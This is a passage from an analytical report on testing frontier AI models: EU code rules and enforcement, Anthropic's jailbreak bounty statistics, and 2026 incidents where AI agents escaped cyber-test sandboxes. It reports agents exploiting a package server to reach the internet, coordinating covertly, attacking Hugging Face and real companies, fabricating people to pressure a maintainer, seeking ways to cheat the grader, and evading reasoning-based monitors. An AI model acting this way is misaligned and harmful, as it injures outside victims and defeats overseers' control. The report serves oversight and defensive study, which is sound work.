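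There are two exceptions. The first applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the developer knows well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This could cover a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, which would otherwise need weeks of testing that would reveal very little.

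A reference model must normally have been through the full assessment. But models released before the code came out in July 2025 also qualify if the developer has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. A developer can therefore avoid an outside test of a new model by comparing it with an older one that no outsider tested. The exception becomes less useful to developers as their new models outperform those of 2025.

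The second exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable accepts, it can proceed without an external evaluation but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code does not specify how large that allowance should be.

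### What the regulator receives

The developer collects its results in a model report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities and what access the testers had. The developer includes any reports written by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality permits. If no external evaluator tested the model, the developer must justify that.

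For every relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office may ask for more. Five samples help readers understand what the test involved but are unlikely to reveal rare faults. If a software error had stopped the model from using its tools in 2 per cent of runs, five samples would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of those runs, and 100 samples would have an 87 per cent chance.

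The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the developer does not have to wait for approval. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and receive the full one up to 15 business days later. People could then be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the complete test results. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary leaves out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken the safeguards.

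### Testing after release

A model's risks can change after release, when users connect it to new tools or attackers find new jailbreaks. Developers must update the report if something seriously weakens their case for safety, such as an incident or a better testing method. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or they will release a more capable model in less than a month. If developers plan a change that would weaken the case, they must finish the new assessment before releasing it.

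The code also requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. These evaluators should be able to use the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to see the chains of thought where these exist. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but may apply stricter criteria for the version with the fewest safeguards.

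Under the European safety code (Samwald and colleagues), a developer may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as they follow the developer's disclosure procedure and don't misuse their access. The developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. It also can't train its models on the tests without permission, because doing so would make the tests useless for evaluating the next model.

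### What government testers get

Governments are the other main outside testers, and their access depends on different rules.

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Access and time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU safety code | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Fewest-safeguards version where appropriate; usually at least 20 business days | Voluntary code for meeting a binding duty |
| US CAISI agreements | National-security risks, before and after release | Often a version with reduced or no safeguards; time set by agreement | Voluntary |
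| UK AI Security Institute | Risks from frontier models | Set by agreement | Voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models that qualify through a classified hacking test | Early access for up to 30 days | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance, from 2028 | Audit rather than a fixed period of model testing | Binding |

The European and American periods are similar in length, but the European 20 business days (about four weeks) is the minimum appropriate for most tests under the code, while the American 30 days is a maximum. The American order also gives the government access, whereas the European code lets the developer choose a qualified evaluator.

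Government testing institutes don't depend on a developer for income, and they may know classified details about weapons that a private evaluator can't see. But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement with an institute. An institute would seem to meet the European definition of independence, so one test could serve both purposes if the institute let the developer pass enough of the results to Brussels.

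The Illinois audits instead check whether a developer followed its own procedures, which an auditor can confirm without testing the model. Such an audit would reveal that a company had skipped a promised evaluation, but not necessarily that an evaluation carried out as planned was weak.

### Whether the result counts as evidence

Some researchers doubt that red-teaming is defined well enough to support claims about safety. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research literature and recent industry cases. They found that exercises called red-teaming differed in their purpose, the model version tested, the testers and their resources, and the decisions that followed, and that the purpose was often vague. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", and proposed a list of questions for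 anyone planning or reporting a test.

The code answers many of these questions by requiring a developer to name the risk, identify the version it tested, describe the testers' access and explain how the results affected its decision to release the model. The developer sends these details to the AI Office, but the public summary may omit many of them. Two developers can also follow the code while making very different numbers of attempts and defining acceptable risk differently.

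Samwald and colleagues defend the open wording on the grounds that the best testing methods are still changing. They want developers to be able to use better or more efficient methods without waiting for an amendment to the code, and ask readers to interpret the wording according to its purpose. The drafters also considered numerical performance indicators, but by March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had left these out and made the reporting commitments more precise instead.

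A commentary in AI Frontiers accepts part of this defence. It criticises the code for letting companies decide what level of risk is acceptable, but concedes that regulators would struggle to set standard thresholds for every risk while the field is so young. It contrasts the code with American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aviation engineers can estimate such rates from long experience with parts and accidents, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted biological attacks.

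The drafters are probably right not to fix one number of attempts for every test, since 20 attempts may be plenty for a long hacking task and far too few for a jailbreak that a program can retry thousands of times. But the code could still require a standard way of reporting. If developers had to publish success rates after one, five and 20 attempts, with the cost of each, outsiders could compare models and developers could still use better methods. At present, the value of a reassuring result in a model report depends on how much effort went into the test, which the developer largely decides.

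### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal questions on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

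Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named its recipients, though they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so that figure does not show how many companies had to answer questions about testing.

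All the companies asked about safety had replied by 9 November, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke to reporters in Lisbon. Her officials were still analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Three days earlier, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which agents escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but learned of some cases from the press. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants to know how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

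Virkkunen told the reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. The code requires this of signatories, with two exceptions. But Article 55 does not mention external testers, and recital 114 allows internal tests, so a company that has not signed could challenge her interpretation. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were also disputing how far the Act applies to the cases involving escaped agents. It described the AI Office as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but in November Virkkunen spoke of information requests and said investigations were possible.

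The code's scope also limits what the AI Office can demand. The code guides compliance with a law about models on the EU market, so, as AI Frontiers points out, it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Such a model may be more capable than any on sale, and a loss of control could begin with it.

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories including members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results itself. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office now also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific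 adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. If a developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself.

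## Anthropic's jailbreak bounties: what attack counts can prove

The European safety code does not specify how many failed attacks are enough, so someone has to judge how much reassurance a few thousand provide. Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are a good case for working this out, because the company has published how long people attacked the system, what counted as success and what drawbacks the protection had.

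*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the first version worked. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. A model without refusal training generated questions and answers on each topic, and software translated and reworded them for variety. Two classifiers learned from these examples to tell permitted text from restricted text. One checks the user's prompt, and the other estimates at each token of the answer whether the complete answer will be harmful, cutting it off if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests.

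The bounties were for universal jailbreaks rather than single harmful answers. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the science needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If a novice had a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that imperfect safeguards can still greatly reduce the danger. They assume the steps are independent and equally hard. The argument is weaker if an attacker can keep retrying failed steps.

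### The private bounty

Anthropic ran the first test through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report.

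To grade the attempts, the researchers had models without safeguards answer each question, and a language model turned those answers into a marking scheme. A participant's answer passed if it earned at least half the marks of an average answer from the models without safeguards. Participants sent in 113 reports. Nine had passing answers to more than six questions, but none had passing answers to all ten.

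The headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the logs against participants' self-reported hours, which may have raised the estimate.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the clean result came from a system too restrictive to sell.

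One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The researchers did not count the report because the classifier had worked. Excluding it is fair in a study of classifiers, but a regulator would probably count it because the harmful text still reached the user.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic then trained classifiers that needed less compute and adjusted them to refuse less. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. They added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model.

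From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post on the test, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants passed at least one question and that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

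Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty", which is easy to misread as the private one.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration | Successor system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed a question | Not published |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours; over 300,000 chats | About 1,736 hours; 198,000 attempts |
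| Criterion for a universal jailbreak | Half the detail of an unprotected answer, on all ten questions | One method yielding detailed answers to all eight questions | Half the detail of an unprotected answer, on all eight questions |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case | None |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
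| Extra compute | Not published | 23.7% | About 1% |

### The successor system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Their main change was an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the prompt that produced it. It worked better than the older design but used 50 per cent more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce this.

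The production version starts with a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer. In one worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly eight billion for a small separate model. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The probe can be set to flag requests more readily because a flag only sends the request to the larger classifier.

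The researchers tested four designs in paid red-teaming campaigns. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
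| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last-generation design yielded four universal jailbreaks and the exchange classifier one.

The savings are large and fairly certain, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from very few high-risk vulnerabilities. If the production system were as weak as the last-generation one, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The campaigns also differed. For the last two designs, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants practice questions with marking schemes. The four designs also protected three different Claude models.

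The refusal figures also need careful reading. Anthropic describes the newer system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, and the drop from that rate is just under a third.

### What zero successes prove

Suppose every attack has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, and no attack affects another. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest success rate reasonably consistent with seeing no successes. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

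| Attacks, all failed | 95% upper bound on p | Successes in ten million attacks at that rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 1% |

So 3,000 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, ten million comparable requests would produce about 10,000 successes, and one persistent person would probably break the system within 1,000 tries. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers would need three million attacks without a success.

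These figures don't apply directly to the private bounty, where 3,000 was a number of hours. Counting people may be more sensible. None of the 183 participants succeeded, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 1.6 per cent, so a thousand similar people could include as many as 16 who would succeed.

In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, a rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a group of 183, the size of the private bounty, would find none about 58 per cent of the time. The private bounty could therefore easily have found no universal jailbreak even if its system was as vulnerable as the public one. The comparison is rough, since the prototype was stricter and Anthropic counted participants differently.

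The two-stage design shows most clearly how attack counts can mislead. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, and the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about one in 190,000. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in that design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

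### Why real attacks break the formula

Attackers learn from each failure, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The 300,000 chats in the public demonstration came from 339 people, or about 885 each. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per person and r is the correlation between them. Nobody has published r for jailbreaks. Even a modest r of 0.1 would make the 300,000 chats equivalent to only about 3,400 independent ones, and the upper bound on the attack success rate after a clean result would rise from 0.001 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

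The chance of success also changes during a test. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it could have reported that nobody had passed all eight questions. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, it keeps working until the developer fixes the fault, so anyone who copies it may succeed on the first try. The average success rate over earlier attempts is a poor guide to that person's chances.

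Paid volunteers are also not a random sample of future attackers. A state laboratory can spend more than $15,000, and new methods appear after a test ends. Participants in the private bounty earned their reward once they got an answer with half the detail an unprotected model would give, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Other differences made the tests harder on the safeguards than real life would be. Participants in the demonstration could have a program grade their answers immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also didn't update the classifiers during the week or investigate users who repeatedly triggered them, though it could do both in ordinary use. These differences probably matter a lot for a novice but much less for an expert who can recognise a good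 answer.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, including classifiers against hacking. Within three days the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards, and it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

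Anthropic considers the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. That percentage covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks unreported ones.

Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for people who find ways to get hacking help from Fable 5. It already had a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems. Open-ended programmes help find faults, but a low number of reports could mean strong safeguards or few people trying. Anthropic would have to publish the failed attempts too for readers to tell which.

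### Forecasting rare failures

A test that records only success or failure doesn't measure how close a model came to failing. Two models that each give no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts get the same score. Yet one model's riskiest prompt might have a one in 50 chance of producing a harmful answer if someone sent it again, while the other's might have a one in a million chance.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses this information to predict failures that a small test would probably miss. The researchers estimate each prompt's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, for example by running it many times, and focus on the highest values. They then apply extreme value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records. On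 a suitable scale, the highest values fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to much larger numbers of prompts. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

This could help a developer with 10,000 test prompts estimate the worst case among ten million. But the extra prompts must come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users but a doubtful one for attackers who change their methods. A forecast based on the first five days of the public demonstration might have missed the jailbreak in the last two days if it came from a new idea rather than a variation on an old one that happened to work.

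### Expert time as a measure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to break a system. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time taken can distinguish between those systems even though the success rate is 100 per cent for all of them.

The time needed for a biological-misuse jailbreak rose 40-fold, from ten minutes to seven hours, between two models released six months apart, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by an AISI researcher. The gains are uneven, since in one comparison jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability scores explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to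 engineering work on safeguards.

Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle to a novice, who may never manage it, but a minor one to a well-funded group. The measure also covers only the original search, so if someone publishes the method, the next attacker may need only a few minutes.

Estimates of the effort needed to break a system also depend on whose hours the testers count. One participant found the only high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system after 30 hours, while all participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who failed, so it would make a system look easy to break even if one participant had simply been lucky. The total is a better guide to the effort required for a search by many people, though it is very uncertain with only one finding. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive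 at the end of a trial, and their methods for including those patients would also work for unsuccessful attackers.

### Why success rates don't line up

Anthropic's figures show how much an attack success rate depends on the test. Claude with ordinary refusal training and no classifiers had an attack success rate of about 14 per cent on a sample of prompts from the private bounty. A later version of the same model had a rate of 86 per cent on a collection of synthetic jailbreak prompts.

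The difference comes mostly from how the researchers chose the prompts. They removed synthetic prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. They sampled the bounty prompts at random, and even a model without safeguards gave a passing answer to only about 16 per cent of them. The grading also differed, since a bounty answer needed half the marks of an answer from a model without safeguards, while a synthetic-test answer had to cover a quarter of the topics and pass further checks.

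Adding classifiers reduced the rate from 14 to 0.5 per cent on the bounty sample, a 28-fold reduction, and from 86 to 4.4 per cent on the synthetic prompts, a 20-fold reduction. The final rates differ ninefold, so comparing them without their baselines would exaggerate the difference in safety between the two systems.

Comparisons between organisations are harder still. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants launched 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000, or about 3.3 per cent, succeeded. That success rate is about 6,600 times the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's production system.

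The ratio can't be used to rank safety because the two tests defined success differently. An attack in the competition succeeded if it made an agent break one rule, for example by making an unauthorised payment, while a single attack in Anthropic's test had to get detailed answers to at least six weapons questions. The competition does show why a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring, since Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within ten to 100 attempts.

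A fair ranking needs the same attackers, budget, questions and grader for every system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test that ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four frontier models. The test found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in two of the models and none in the other two. This is good evidence that the first two are less secure, but it doesn't show which of the other two is more secure, or that either is free of jailbreaks.

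### What people and programs find

Automated red-teaming is cheap and repeatable. Anthropic generated 10,000 synthetic attacks and could rerun them after every change to the classifiers, which would be impractical with 183 people. Automated tests are therefore good for measuring how well a system resists known methods and their variations, and for catching fixes that reintroduce old vulnerabilities. MLCommons, an industry group that runs shared AI tests, used a common set of attacks on 39 models, and all of them did worse under attack than in their ordinary safety tests.

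A fixed collection of attacks can't adapt to the system being tested. In Anthropic's synthetic test, no single way of altering the prompts got answers to all ten questions. People attacking a similarly protected model in the public demonstration then found a universal jailbreak within a week. Participants in the private bounty also discovered the error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it, and they exposed a weakness in the grading. Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. A program that uses the same grader to choose its best attacks may well exploit this weakness without anyone noticing.

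Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers need regular human testing as well as synthetic tests, because a team that relies on a benchmark can fit its safeguards to that benchmark. But human testers are expensive, get bored, and choose the approaches they already know. The experts who broke the two-stage design combined their skill with automated tools, and a serious attacker would presumably do the same.

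### A comparable report

Companies are trying to agree on how to rate jailbreaks. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft 0-to-4 scale for jailbreaks that enable hacking. The score depends on what the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since proposed a similar system that scores each component from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

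Both scales describe the seriousness of one jailbreak. Neither gives the effort behind the search, so they can't turn a clean bounty into a comparable result. For that, a test report would need at least:

- the exact model and safeguards, and any changes during the test
- the number of attackers, their skills, tools and rewards, and what they knew about the system
- the hours and attempts, including those of people who found nothing
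- the target questions, the pass mark and the grader's error rate
- results per attempt and per person, with their statistical uncertainty
- the same attacks run on a model without the safeguards
- the harmless requests refused and the extra compute
- successful attacks from outside the test, and faults in the surrounding software

The target questions and successful prompts have to stay confidential because they could help an attacker. A regulator or testing institute could hold them while the developer publishes the rest.

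Grading errors can decide a close result. In the public demonstration, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and about 10 per cent on the fourth question. The company later calculated that running the grader again would have changed 0.26 per cent of all outcomes. That rate matters little when half the attacks succeed, but it is hundreds of times the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities in the successor system. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

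## The 2026 test escapes: containing a dangerous evaluation

A test of whether a model can break into computers is safe only if the model can't reach other people's computers. During 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of outside companies while taking cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards meant to stop their models from hacking, so the test environment was the main barrier between the models and outside systems.

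### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, where an agent has to retrieve hidden text called a flag. In July, OpenAI ran the test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet.

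The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server, used it to get online and left messages there for one another. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents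 ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags, but wrongly assumed that the program would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for cheating, so such a flag would apparently have passed. The test could therefore have overstated the models' hacking skill even if no agent had left its sandbox.

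OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but the people on call advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. The server crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

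Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the main breach ended, and its staff linked the alert to the break-in the next day. The company then stopped the test, shut down the research model and secured its weights.

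The outside investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but OpenAI's response was outside its scope, so it can't show whether the repairs will work. The researchers spent six days on site and were not paid. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers report no important redactions beyond those they mention.

### Open connections at a contractor

Two days after OpenAI went public, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, in six of which models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six involved environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run security tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the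 models didn't need to break out of the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

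US Rep. Casar's office complained to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint looked stronger in August, when Anthropic discovered that its review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

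Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also got online because of a setup error in a test with Irregular. Unnamed sources quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model broke into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

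### A government test on the open internet

Britain's AISI had a different problem because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It wanted to measure what they could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, so it had also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

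Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs (out of 43 that used it) and GPT-5.6 Sol for one (out of 35). These rates are hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left instructions and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

On 28 July, a security alert flagged unusual data leaving the test. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, but the behaviour had started three days earlier. Willison was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions at all, and thought attacks on real targets were a predictable result. AISI concedes that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

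### What a safe test needs

All three organisations have since changed how they run such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains the most detailed list of practices. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices.

| Requirement | What went wrong | What has changed |
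|---|---|---|
| Isolation that testers try to break | OpenAI's sandbox had a way out through a shared server; Irregular's environments were online by mistake | OpenAI is adding independent layers of network control; Anthropic's partners should check isolation before every evaluation |
| Written scope | Anthropic's prompts didn't limit where to look for the flag; AISI's didn't forbid deceiving people | Anthropic's partners should list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries |
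| Solvable tasks | Agents with impossible tasks looked for other routes | Anthropic's partners and AISI check that a solution exists; OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is broken |
| Live monitoring | OpenAI's monitors didn't cover the test; Anthropic mostly reviewed samples afterwards | OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor high-risk tests as they run; AISI is introducing this |
| Stop rule | OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue | OpenAI's staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
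| Notification | Each organisation chose when to tell the people affected | OpenAI is defining who decides |

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, so a single check is not enough. Anthropic wants the model under test to try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This trial needs many runs. If a model escapes once in 1,000 runs on average, 50 trial runs would have a 95 per cent chance of finding no escapes, and a full evaluation of 10,000 runs would produce about ten.

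Anthropic now prefers to word the scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a statement that there is no access. If the statement is false, a model may conclude that whatever it has reached is part of the exercise. An instruction still applies when the network is set up wrongly.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight. When Anthropic ran similar monitors over its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a record of the addresses the model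 contacts.

Slow response is another weakness. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have up to 30 minutes to decide what to do, so an agent could continue for an hour. Anthropic's system blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. This will sometimes ruin a legitimate run, but having to repeat a run is much less serious than a break-in.

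### Testing with the safeguards off

The European code tells developers to give evaluators model versions with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and these incidents happened under that condition. The code's approach is reasonable, but testers don't have to remove every protection at once. After the breach, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. A tester could keep some of those instructions while switching off the classifiers that block hacking, but would first have to check that the instructions don't also lower the model's score on legitimate tasks.

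Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws prescribe network isolation, live monitoring or a stop rule for a test. Article 55 of the Act does require adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure, which a regulator could interpret as covering test environments.

The laws require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but not to the company whose systems a model has entered. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three incidents, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A legal duty to warn victims would make such warnings standard practice, though it wouldn't help victims whose break-ins the developer hasn't found.

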